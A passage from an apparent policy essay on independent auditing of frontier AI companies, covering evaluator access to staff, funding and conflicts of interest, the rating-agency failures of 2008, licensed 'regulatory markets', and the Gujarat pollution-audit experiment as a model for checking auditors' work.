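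The remedy for both concerns is to specify in the contract what staff may tell evaluators, and to protect staff who keep to those terms. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for employees to report to auditors. American law already protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, and forbids directors from misleading an auditor. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees speak to the evaluators, and Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. This protects OpenAI's secrets well, but Apollo is unlikely to meet the employee who could tell it the most.

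RBC-Ukraine also reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access. If other companies do the same, they will need rules for informal conversations as well as formal interviews.

### People and money

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo had between 15 and 20, so the six people at OpenAI would have made up at least 30% of Apollo's staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. There are probably enough people to assess the leading companies at the lower assurance levels, but not if every developer wanted AAL-3.

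Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for AI auditing. In finance, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees raises doubts about the firm's independence. An AI auditor could hardly stay below those thresholds. If its income came equally from the six companies that signed the accord, each would supply about 17%. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and more than ten to get below 10%, and there aren't that many leading developers. Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors should also take on other work.

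Refusing companies' money solves only part of the problem, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to see its next model. A developer embarrassed by one evaluation may choose a different evaluator for the next. METR, Transluce and other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common terms. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results, but it can't make a developer invite an evaluator back.

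### Paid auditors or licensed verifiers

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the danger of letting companies choose and pay the firms that assess them. Banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds paid agencies to rate them, and could switch to a more generous agency. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The analysts may have been honest, but their firms could lose customers by being strict. A developer that can choose among several AI auditors would put them under the same pressure, and an auditor's mistake might lead to deaths as well as financial losses.

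Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as a way to keep private checkers but reduce the pressure on them. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any whose standards fall. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar model called independent verification organisations, the term used in California's SB 813.

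The proposal makes good use of expertise that governments lack, and the risk of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to report findings its customer won't like. But American regulators had officially designated the main rating agencies too, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. This guaranteed the agencies customers without making them careful. A licence helps only if the government can identify verifiers that do bad work.

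A government can judge verifiers by outcomes more easily for some harms than for others. If agents certified by one verifier keep deleting customers' files, accident figures will soon show it. But a lax verifier and a strict one could both have no biological attacks on their records for ten years, and the government would learn which was lax only after a disaster. For such harms, it would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a body to do this, modelled on the board that has inspected American auditors since the Enron scandal.

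An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests what such a body should do. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common pool and used surprise repeat measurements to check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories later polluted less.

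The practice of measuring smoke a second time to check an auditor's work carries over fairly well to AI. A public body could give a second auditor the same model and records, without warning the first, and compare the two reports. The EU's AI Office could already use its power to appoint experts in much this way. However, a model's knowledge of biology is harder to measure twice than smoke, and a common pool for AI auditors would need money from every developer.
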